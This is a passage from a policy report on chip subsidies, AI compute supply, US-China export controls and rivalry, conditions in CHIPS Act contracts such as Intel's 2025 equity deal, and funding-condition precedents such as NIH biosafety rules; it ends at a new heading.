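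Private money also goes to the bottleneck faster. In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). The government's award to Amkor was at most $407 million. By October, Nvidia had made billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other parts, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

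Companies with this much money and such urgent demand would probably expand memory and packaging without a subsidy. Public money has more influence over where they build. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that constructing a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. This can be consistent with the earlier estimate that a finished American fab costs twice as much, because the machines inside cost about the same everywhere. If construction were a quarter of the cost of a Taiwanese fab, making it four to five times as expensive would raise the cost of the whole fab to 1.75 to 2 times as much.

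For TSMC, the direct grant closes little of that gap and matters less than the tax credit. The grant equals only about 2.5 percent of the company's currently planned investment in Arizona.

### The time from subsidy to compute

TSMC chose its Phoenix site in 2020 and was producing Blackwell chips there by October 2025. That took about five years, even though TSMC was an experienced builder using a process that already worked in Taiwan. Congress passed the CHIPS Act during construction, and the government awarded TSMC the money shortly before the first fab began volume production. Other American projects with awards have milestones as late as 2033.

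AI moves much faster. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, about three a week. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that pace held for five years, quarterly sales of computing power would grow about a hundredfold. A fab sized to meet a tenth of today's demand for compute could then meet only a thousandth of demand if it opened five years from now.

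A delayed fab would fall less far behind than the growth in AI computing power implies, because much of that growth comes from better chips, not more of them. Nvidia's output in units rises by only about 30 percent from 2025 to 2026, and a new fab running a current process also benefits from better designs. But the delay can leave a plant a generation behind. The first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips while the leading designers are moving to 3 nanometers. The second will reach 3 nanometers in 2027, and Nvidia plans to adopt a 1.6-nanometer process in 2028.

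Once a fab is running, its chips reach developers fairly quickly. A processor leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and is packaged about eight weeks before shipping. Building and equipping a plant takes much longer, so a new subsidy granted in late 2026 can do little for AI before about 2029. A subsidy can help sooner if it pays for more equipment in an existing plant.

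### How much the subsidies have added

Subsidized American plants have probably added almost no AI compute for the United States and its allies so far. Plants in Arizona make a noticeable share of the logic chips for AI accelerators, but those chips were not scarce until recently, and the subsidized American plants for packaging and memory have not opened.

South Korea's subsidies could have had a larger effect because they support HBM, the scarcest part. If the tax credits raised HBM supply by 5 percent in 2026 and other parts were available, Nvidia could make about 5 percent more accelerators, or over 1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei's entire output. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since SK Hynix and Samsung might have built the same plants without the credits.

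American subsidies could matter more by 2030. Suppose the United States makes 20 percent of the bloc's leading-edge logic by then, and between a quarter and a half of that capacity would not exist anywhere without the subsidies. The bloc would have 5 to 10 percent more logic, and the same percentage more accelerators if logic, rather than memory or packaging, were the limit. Nvidia's output should approach 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, so at that scale the subsidies would add 5 to 10 million a year. They would add almost nothing if memory is still the limit, or if the Arizona fabs mostly replace fabs in Taiwan. TSMC still has more than 90 percent of its capacity in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis, and plans 13 more plants there.

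China's subsidies have added more compute relative to the country's total. Both SMIC and CXMT grew with state investment, and foreign foundries cannot legally make Huawei's accelerators. At most, the subsidies account for nearly all of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. About 500,000 is a better estimate of what China can sustain, since the rest depends on foreign memory. China might have produced some of this compute without subsidies, because export controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to pay for domestic chips. Even the higher figure is no more than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

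In Epoch AI's favorable case for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI also considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM wafers from the end of 2026 reasonable. If output grew in proportion, that would give about half as many H100-equivalents. Both cases assume that SMIC can supply enough processors and that CXMT learns to make HBM with few defects.

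If Nvidia only doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would still make only 3 to 9 percent as much compute. But Huawei's 6 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would be three to nine times all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. Chinese subsidies could therefore greatly expand what Chinese developers can train and run, even while the gap with the United States remained very large.

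## How AI companies and governments behave when rivals gain chips

Whether extra chips speed up an AI race depends on what developers do with them and how rivals respond. Subsidized plants have added too few chips so far to test either effect. Export controls provide a better test, because the US government has used them since 2022 to reduce one side's supply of chips.

### Scarcity since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia developed the H800, an accelerator that complied with the early limits, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. The controls raised the cost of AI development in China but did not stop it.

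*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese research adapted after 2022 by moving toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models. The paper also tracks forks, the copies of shared code that programmers make so they can change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States.

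The timing fits the idea that chip scarcity pushed Chinese developers toward open and efficient models, but does not prove it. A popular model released in the same weeks would also attract forks, and both governments favored open-source AI before the controls. Chinese companies kept using advanced American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, so the years since 2022 don't show what a laboratory can do without those chips.

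### The 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Until November 2026, US law did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia accelerators they could not buy. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said its new rule should prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls.

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 19, a supplier of advanced US chips has needed a license if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million points on a scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s at about 16,000 points each. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) also gives the figure of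 750. That is about 0.04 percent of the compute China had accumulated by the end of 2025. Linked data centers count as one, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run among connected sites. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, trains them on compute it rents abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

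If the forecast is right, compute has a strong effect on speed. In Gan's race model, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its pace, so a laboratory whose pace halves has lost about three-quarters of its compute. A loss that large is plausible for a company that trains abroad. Under the same assumption, if American subsidies add 5 to 10 percent to the bloc's compute by 2030, they would shorten a six-month interval between models by only four to nine days. These figures are rough, since release dates also depend on product plans and the length of training runs.

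The doubling is only a forecast from anonymous sources, and it assumes a complete cut-off. Moonshot is also looking for other suppliers. Two weeks before the rule took effect, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that the company wanted Nvidia capacity in Europe. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

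Another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, has already missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). A person familiar with the company partly blamed American companies' safeguards against copying and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule came too late in November to explain much of the original delay.

Z.ai has partly opened a data center that runs on Chinese chips, which gives it a fallback. Chinese subsidies could affect AI development most by helping SMIC and CXMT make a replacement for rented Nvidia accelerators. But extra chips would not all go into training. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi K3 subscribers because it lacked the compute to meet demand (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A company in that position has a commercial reason to serve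 customers before it trains a larger model.

Chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent are still available to everyone else. Asian data centers have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 within weeks, according to The Business Times. Other changes in demand may have contributed. The rental control mostly moves compute from one bloc to the other, while a subsidy can increase the world's total. Evidence that a control slowed Chinese developers therefore doesn't show that a subsidy would speed up both sides.

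### How far Chinese models trail

Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the files that let others run a model on their own computers. Researchers can therefore compare these open-weight models with the best American ones, most of which have private weights. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between the date a publicly available model with private weights first reached the same score on a general index and the open-weight model's release.

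Other estimates concern cyber ability, the skill of finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber index from Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a broader estimate by Firefox maker Mozilla.

| Estimate | Chinese models | Ability | Lag |
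|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release on November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, on December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models as a group | General | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The AI Security Institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese models seem to have been catching up on cyber tasks. All these estimates use public release dates, but American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider.

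A lag of a few months is small for a country that has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Chip access also can't explain why the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails by 177 days, since Amazon designs its own accelerators and faces no export controls. Ergo is about three months behind Moonshot's model.

One explanation for the small Chinese gap is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, linked more than 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic and the US government both have an interest in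 making that case, so the account of a person familiar with Moonshot is stronger evidence. This person said new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and it had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead.

Developers have also become more efficient. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three to four times larger. Talent is another explanation. Jin and colleagues note that China has a large scientific workforce and publishes more AI research than any other country, but the number of papers is weak evidence of skill at training the largest models. These explanations are hard to separate because a skilled team gets more out of both its chips and the answers it copies.

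Access to American chips also played a part. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 accelerators in Thailand. According to reporting cited by Cornelißen, overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for developing Kimi K3. The small gap is therefore not good evidence that chips don't matter.

Distillation makes Chinese progress depend partly on American progress, because a model trained on the outputs of a better model tends to be better itself. An American subsidy that sped up American laboratories could therefore help their Chinese rivals too, much as foundries learn from each other's production. If safeguards against distillation keep improving, Chinese laboratories will have to do more of the work with their own compute, and their speed should depend more on their supply of chips.

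### Companies that cite rivals

A rival's progress can also affect how careful a company is. The clearest case is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing AI catastrophes. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but it dropped that promise on February 24, 2026.

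An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited lessons from more than two years of using its safety policy.

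Comparing the two policies confirms the change, but the only evidence of the motive is Anthropic's own statements. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons might also blame competitors. Anthropic didn't mention chips or China in the quoted statements, and its main competitors include the American companies OpenAI and Google. The case is good evidence that a company will cite rivalry as a reason for weakening a safety promise, but weak evidence that foreign chip capacity leads companies to weaken such promises.

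Anthropic kept a narrower promise. TIME reported that it would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), retains it. The promise resembles the behavior in models where a leader can be more cautious than a company in a close race. It will be evidence for those models only if Anthropic concludes that it is far enough ahead and then slows down.

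On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit, according to The Next Web. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. If companies held back mainly because others also did, a shared limit would remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for its change. But a proposal is easy to make, and it doesn't show that OpenAI would delay a model if its rivals refused.

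### How governments reacted to Kimi K3

The US reaction to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is an example of how the government responds when a foreign rival gains ground. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) described the alarm that the 2.8-trillion-parameter model caused in Silicon Valley. Kratsios made his accusations on July 22. The next day, American and British officials published a joint test of how well the model could turn software flaws into working attacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By July 28, Americans were debating whether to ban Chinese open models (Feng, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, 2026). The rule on overseas data centers followed in November.

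The US government mostly tried to slow the rival down and assess the danger. It did not visibly relax safety requirements for American developers, although the racing argument implies that it would if fear of China drove safety policy. The release may not have caused the November rule, because officials had already spent months looking at how Chinese companies got around the controls, and in May they had reaffirmed the ban on selling them Blackwell chips.

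The November rule did remove one security measure. It formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including export controls on the weights of some AI models. The Commerce Department had stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The known pressure to weaken these controls therefore came from American companies and allies, well before Kimi K3.

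Officials now also cite the AI race to justify support for chip-making. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, lists reviving American chip manufacturing among its goals. But President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue, and the Commerce Department had promised most of the money by January 2025. Fear of Chinese AI may explain why the government has since spent more on AI memory and optical links, but it can't be the main reason for the original awards.

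At the opening of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's President Xi Jinping, by contrast, called for open-source development and international cooperation, though his government also backs very large AI clusters. Speeches in either country are a poor guide to whether officials would give up precautions to move faster, because leaders have reasons to sound determined at home and cooperative abroad.

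### Rivals at home and the value of a lead

Competition between companies in the same country may speed up AI more than foreign chips do. On Raschka's index, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached a score of 323 by June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 had reached 337 by September 1, and Fable 5.2 led with 368 on December 3. Anthropic made these gains even though Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

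That pace fits commercial competition with OpenAI and Google at least as well as it fits fear of China. It doesn't rule out fear, because a company may not feel safe with a lead of two or three months. A better test would compare how soon American companies release new models after a Chinese advance and after an equally large advance by another American company. If the timing were the same, foreign rivalry would add little to the effect of ordinary competition.

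Anthropic's policy change also counts against the simplest version of the argument that a lead allows caution. The United States had received about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet an American company weakened its promise to pause. Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that a company responds to its own lead, and that Anthropic did not have a seven-to-one advantage over OpenAI or Google. But that reply weakens the case for using chip subsidies to encourage caution, because chips from a subsidized plant in Arizona may go to several competing American developers. They can therefore widen the national lead without giving any one company more room to slow down.

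A national lead could still be useful if the government made every domestic developer slow down together. The size of the lead would determine how long the slowdown could last before a foreign rival caught up. The company leaders who say they can't slow down alone are asking for something like this. Their statements are the main evidence so far that companies would accept such a rule, but companies often support regulation in general while opposing particular requirements.

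Experiments and games let researchers vary who is ahead, which they can't do with historical cases. The race experiment with 338 participants gave only modest support to the idea that being ahead makes players act more safely. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, reported from 43 sessions that races were destabilizing and that players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain. These are patterns the facilitators noticed without a controlled comparison, so their account is closer to informed opinion than to a test of how real companies or governments would behave.

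## Conditions written into chip subsidy contracts

Governments that subsidize chip plants can attach conditions, and recipients have accepted limits on where they build, whom they do research with and how they hire. These conditions mainly affect the first link in the chain, from subsidy to capacity, because they influence which plants companies build and in which bloc. They also show which terms chipmakers will accept and which ones governments later drop.

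### The ten-year limit on expansion in China

A company that takes a US CHIPS Act award may not materially expand its chip-making capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The ban also applies to the rest of its corporate group. Congress set the ban in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, but left many of the details to the Commerce Department.

Commerce defined "material expansion" in NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). Any new plant counts as a material expansion, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An existing plant may raise its capacity by up to 5 percent over the ten years by adding production lines or other space. The limit is 10 percent for plants that make legacy chips, meaning older types such as logic at 28 nanometers and above. A Chinese plant that starts 1.2 million wafers a year could therefore add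 60,000, or 120,000 if it makes legacy chips. A recipient may still build a new legacy plant in China if the plant mainly serves the Chinese market.

These exceptions do not help anyone make AI accelerators. The legacy category excludes the three-dimensional transistors used in leading-edge logic. It also excludes stacked chips connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. Companies make HBM this way, so a subsidized company could not open an HBM plant in China.

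Commerce limits the size of existing Chinese plants by counting wafers rather than computing power or memory. A company can still get more memory from the same number of wafers by installing better machines, if export controls allow it to buy them.

Chipmakers objected to parts of the draft rule. In its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that Congress had expressly exempted existing legacy plants. Commerce kept a cap on those plants anyway, but dropped a definition that would have treated any transaction of $100,000 as significant.

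A recipient that plans to expand must notify the Commerce Department, which has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If it does, the company can keep its award by proving within 45 days that it has abandoned the plan, or by negotiating an agreement that reduces the security risk. Otherwise it must repay the whole award.

### The ban on joint research

Recipients may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, in fields that the Commerce Department has listed as security risks. The term covers any company based in China and companies elsewhere in which the Chinese government holds at least a quarter of the shares, votes or board seats.

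The penalty is again the full award, but here Commerce cannot negotiate a milder one because Congress ordered it to recover all the money. Violating the ban does require intent, however. The law firm Orrick concluded in *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022) that a recipient would have to take several deliberate steps to trigger the penalty.

After companies complained that the draft would disrupt ordinary business, Commerce exempted research within a company, work on international standards, customer support and sharing designs with a manufacturer. It refused to exempt joint work between equipment makers and their suppliers because it thought such work could help China's military obtain advanced chips. Research already under way could continue if the company listed it in its contract.

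Commerce also worried that a parent company could take the money through a subsidiary and do the forbidden research itself, so it reserved the right to penalize a recipient for what related companies do. In those cases, it can choose a smaller penalty.

The two bans differ most in how easily officials can detect a violation. NIST expected to spend little on monitoring expansion because a fab takes years to build and the trade press follows every project. Research is much harder to detect, and one commenter on the draft warned that China could easily set up small research entities that would be difficult to track.

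### The same limit in the tax credit

The investment tax credit has a similar limit on expansion, which the IRS (2024) implemented in final regulations. A company that expands in China must repay the full credit, according to EY's *Final regulations implement the advanced manufacturing investment credit* (2024). As with the grants, the company has 45 days after a warning to abandon the plan. Expansions that mainly involve legacy chips are exempt under *26 U.S.C. § 50*.

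The ten-year limit starts on the date of the award for a grant, and when the company puts the equipment into use for the tax credit. If a company won a grant in November 2024 and opens the fab in 2028, the grant's limit ends in 2034 and the tax credit's in 2038.

Unlike the grants, the credit does not ban joint research, require profit sharing or set terms for workers. A company that objects to those conditions can skip the grant and still claim the credit, which may be worth much more.

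### What Intel promised in 2024

Most other terms come from contracts that Commerce negotiated with each company. Intel had to describe its contract to investors in a *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice American companies file after a major event. The award was worth up to $7.8 billion for 12 facilities in four states, plus $65 million for training workers.

The Commerce Department agreed to reimburse Intel for money it had spent, once each project reached its milestones. Some milestones concerned construction and wafer production, and others required Intel to win outside customers for its foundry. Intel had already met enough of them to qualify for at least $1 billion in 2024, according to Bend Bulletin's *Intel gets $7.9 billion chips award for US factory expansion* (2024).

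The contract also included profit sharing. If a project's total cash flow passed an agreed threshold, Intel would pay Commerce part of the excess, up to 75 percent of the award for that project. Intel promised to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States from 2024 through 2028, and accepted limits on selling control of the company or its foundry.

One clause in the full contract that Intel filed addressed the lack of customers that later slowed its Ohio fab. If Intel sold its processor design business, the buyer would have to order at least 60 percent of its leading-edge chips from Intel's foundry.

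The security terms were modest. Intel declared that it had "commercially reasonable" plans for cybersecurity and incident response, in line with normal industry practice. Government auditors could inspect the projects and their records, but Intel did not have to show them its manufacturing recipes. The statute also requires every applicant to have a plan for reducing security risks in its supply chain and, where relevant, policies against counterfeit chips.

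### Chips for the military

Intel has a separate contract under the Secure Enclave program, which the Defense Department oversees with CHIPS Act money. Intel (2024) says it is meant to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the government. The contract was worth about $3 billion when the company announced its main award. It was one reason Commerce cut that award from a preliminary $8.5 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government awards reduced CHIPS Act funding for Intel* (2024).

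Intel's filings describe how the government pays for Secure Enclave but not what security Intel must provide. A related section of the law gives some idea of the standard. It requires participants in the Defense Department's partnerships for making secure chips to be able to find and reduce supply chain risks and meet set standards for supply chain and operational security. These duties are stricter than the terms in Intel's commercial contract, probably because the government will use the chips itself.

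### Wages, childcare and the dispute over social conditions

Congress included some social conditions in the law. Builders of subsidized plants must pay construction workers at least the prevailing local wage. Applicants must also commit to investing in workers and the community, including through training and programs for disadvantaged people.

The Biden administration's 2023 call for applications required companies asking for more than $150 million to submit a plan for providing affordable childcare to construction and plant workers, a condition the law did not mention.

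Critics argued that every added goal makes a program slower and more expensive. The columnist Ezra Klein made this case in the New York Times in 2023, although he shared many of the administration's goals. Scissors later objected to the diversity provisions.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, replied that childcare would help build the fabs. Chipmakers and construction companies were short of workers, and she argued that they could not hire and keep enough women without childcare. But childcare could have done little to supply the experienced equipment installers that TSMC lacked in Arizona.

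The evidence that social conditions delayed projects is also thin. In the Congressional Research Service's review, the companies and local officials who explained delays did not cite childcare or wage terms. One applicant complained in 2024 that getting an award had been slower and more complicated than expected. Social conditions may have contributed by giving officials more plans to review, but nobody appears to have measured their effect separately from that of financial and security checks.

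### How Intel's contract became a shareholding

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel in return for releasing money it had already promised. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reported that the purchase required no new funds. Intel had expected the money as grants, so in effect it gave up shares to get it sooner and with fewer conditions.

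Under the deal described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, Commerce would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the main award at once, and Intel would issue about 275 million shares. Another 159 million shares went into escrow, to be released as the government pays $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave. If that program ends for any reason before Intel has received all the money, the government still gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them.

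On August 27, Commerce amended the original contract. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) from that week, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and Commerce removed the milestones.

| Condition | Source | Status for Intel after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expansion in China | Statute and Commerce rule | Kept |
| Ban on joint research | Statute and Commerce rule | Kept |
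| No award money for dividends or share buybacks | Statute | Kept |
| Prevailing wages for construction | Statute | Kept as far as the law requires |
| Workforce terms beyond the law | Commerce policy and contract | Removed |
| Payment by milestone | Contract | Removed |
| Profit sharing | Contract | Removed |
| Target dates for finishing projects | Statute, with dates set for each award | Unclear |

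Most of the terms that Commerce had negotiated disappeared, but most of those that Congress had written into law survived. Some of the losses affect security. For example, the 2024 contract restricted the use of equipment from certain foreign makers, but Intel did not list that restriction among the surviving terms. The law still forbids using CHIPS Act money to pay for goods from a foreign entity of concern.

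Congress ordered Commerce to recover money progressively from projects that miss their target dates for starting or finishing. Commerce may waive this only if the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and it must notify Congress. Intel's deal discharged its obligations only as far as the law permits, so Intel may still have some duty to meet the dates. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could decide that all or part of the deal was unauthorized.

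### What the shares allow the government to do

The shares give the government little say in how Intel is run. They came without a board seat (SiliconANGLE, *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel*, 2025). The government could not sell any of them for the first year. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with exceptions for matters such as a breach of the deal or a threat to Intel's relationship with the government. It therefore cannot use its votes to make Intel finish the Ohio fab, although the lost milestones had given Intel a financial reason to finish it.

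The deal relies on warrants to keep Intel in the foundry business. If Intel's share of the foundry falls below 51 percent, the government can buy about 240 million more Intel shares at $20 each. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale. The deterrent grows with Intel's share price. At $30 a share, the warrants would be worth about $2.4 billion to the government, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. At $20 or less, they would be worth nothing and would not discourage a sale. They expire in August 2030, the year Intel plans to open the Ohio fab.

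The original contract restricted a sale of Intel's foundry more directly than the new deal does. If Intel moved the foundry into a separate private company, it had to keep at least 50.1 percent of that company, meet a set of conditions, or get the Commerce Department's consent. Some of the conditions would have required the projects and the strategy of making leading-edge chips in the United States to continue after a sale. The new deal still bars selling control to a foreign entity of concern, but otherwise it attaches a financial cost to selling the foundry.

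Supporters of the stake can point out that taxpayers now share in any rise in Intel's value, without the 75 percent cap. The government also has influence beyond its shareholder votes, because it regulates Intel and buys its chips. Intel told investors that this power, combined with the government's shareholding, could discourage other companies from making deals with Intel. The company, which earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad, also warned that foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to it. Analysts disagreed about whether the deal would create a national champion or encourage favoritism and inefficiency.

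### Equity in later awards

The government has not demanded shares from every recipient. GlobalFoundries, which had won up to $1.6 billion in 2024, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. TSMC and Micron raised their investment plans instead of giving up shares. In January 2026, the Commerce Department proposed $277 million in funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion for USA Rare Earth in return for equity. The seven letters of intent from July 2026 also involve minority stakes, including one in GlobalFoundries.

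Companies know about the new equity stakes before they accept the money, whereas Intel had to renegotiate a signed contract. Intel warned that other public bodies might now want to turn its existing grants into shares. A company deciding whether to take a subsidy has to consider that its own grant might be converted too, so renegotiation can make the government's later promises less valuable.

### Conditions in Europe and Asia

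Under the EU's 2023 Chips Act, the European Commission can recognize a new plant as an "integrated production facility" or an "open EU foundry", which brings faster permits. In return, if EU governments declare a chip supply crisis, the Commission can order the plant to make urgently needed chips before it fills other orders. The company can object if the order would be an unreasonable burden.

TSMC's Dresden plant must fill priority orders in a declared chip crisis, and its owners agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany. These orders could help European carmakers or hospitals in a shortage, but not AI developers, who need more advanced chips. EU governments did not declare a crisis in late 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia left carmakers short of chips, so nobody yet knows how well priority orders would work.

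Japan requires companies that receive aid for advanced plants to keep making chips there for at least ten years, increase output when supply is tight and guard against technology leaks. South Korea relies more on tax credits, which leave fewer conditions to negotiate. Under a separate South Korean law, companies need government approval to export the most sensitive technologies developed with state research money.

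Some of the tightest limits on South Korean chipmakers come from conditions on U.S. subsidies. Samsung and SK Hynix both accepted CHIPS Act awards, and both have large memory plants in China. South Korea's government asked the Commerce Department to double the 5 percent limit on expanding those plants, but Commerce kept it. Subsidizing plants in Texas and Indiana thus gave the United States some control over plants in China that it did not fund.

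### Enforcement and its limits

No recipient is publicly known to have lost money for breaking a condition. This is weak evidence that everyone complied, because the first final awards date only from September 2024 and the law keeps companies' submitted records confidential. Commerce must tell congressional committees within 60 days about a violation of the expansion limit, but it does not have to tell the public.

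NIST predicted few violations because the penalty is so large. It estimated that the expansion limit would affect fewer than ten companies and that reviewing their plans would cost the government about $110,000 a year. The limit, the strictest condition in the program, therefore placed no burden on most applicants. The companies with the most to lose also signed, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all have plants in China.

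The program does not seem to have lacked applicants despite its conditions. Raimondo said in February 2024 that leading-edge chipmakers alone had asked for more than $70 billion, against the $28 billion she planned to give them. Nobody knows how many companies decided not to apply.

The threat of a large clawback works better against a healthy company than a weak one. NIST acknowledged that taking money back could affect a recipient's willingness or ability to keep building. Intel was losing money on its foundry in 2025, and recovering the roughly $2.2 billion it had already received would have endangered the plants the award was meant to support. Withholding milestone payments posed a similar problem, because a struggling company is less likely to reach its milestones without the money. Commerce chose to pay Intel early and take shares in the company.

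The Commerce Department's inspector general must audit the program within four years of the first payment, which probably means by late 2028. The audit must cover whether recipients kept their promises to workers and whether Commerce promptly told Congress about any violations of the expansion limit.

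## Conditions on public money in other fields

Chip subsidy contracts are too new to show how recipients behave when a condition becomes costly to meet. Governments have been attaching conditions to money for medicine, roads and energy for longer, and some of those conditions concern safety. These precedents bear on the last link of the chain, because a condition is one way to make a company keep precautions it would be tempted to drop in a race.

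### Laboratory rules that bind a whole institution

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material. The guidelines bind institutions only as a condition of funding, not by law. But an institution that takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including projects that NIH does not fund. NIH (2012) extended the guidelines to synthetic DNA, so institutions with NIH funding only for synthetic work must follow them too.

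Each institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids must have a biosafety committee to review experiments, with at least two members from outside the institution. Breaking the rules can lead to suspension of funding, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. NIH can also restrict money for the institution's other research in the field, so a careless laboratory can put its colleagues' grants at risk, which gives them a reason to watch it.

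NIH has punished individuals, but it does not appear ever to have cut off a whole institution under these rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH cut his funding.

Universities set up the committees, but researchers often ignored their duty to report harm to patients. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH asked other researchers using the same type of virus for their records. They sent in records of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time. NIH could easily check whether a committee existed, but it relied on researchers to report adverse events.

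### Funding rules for dangerous pathogens

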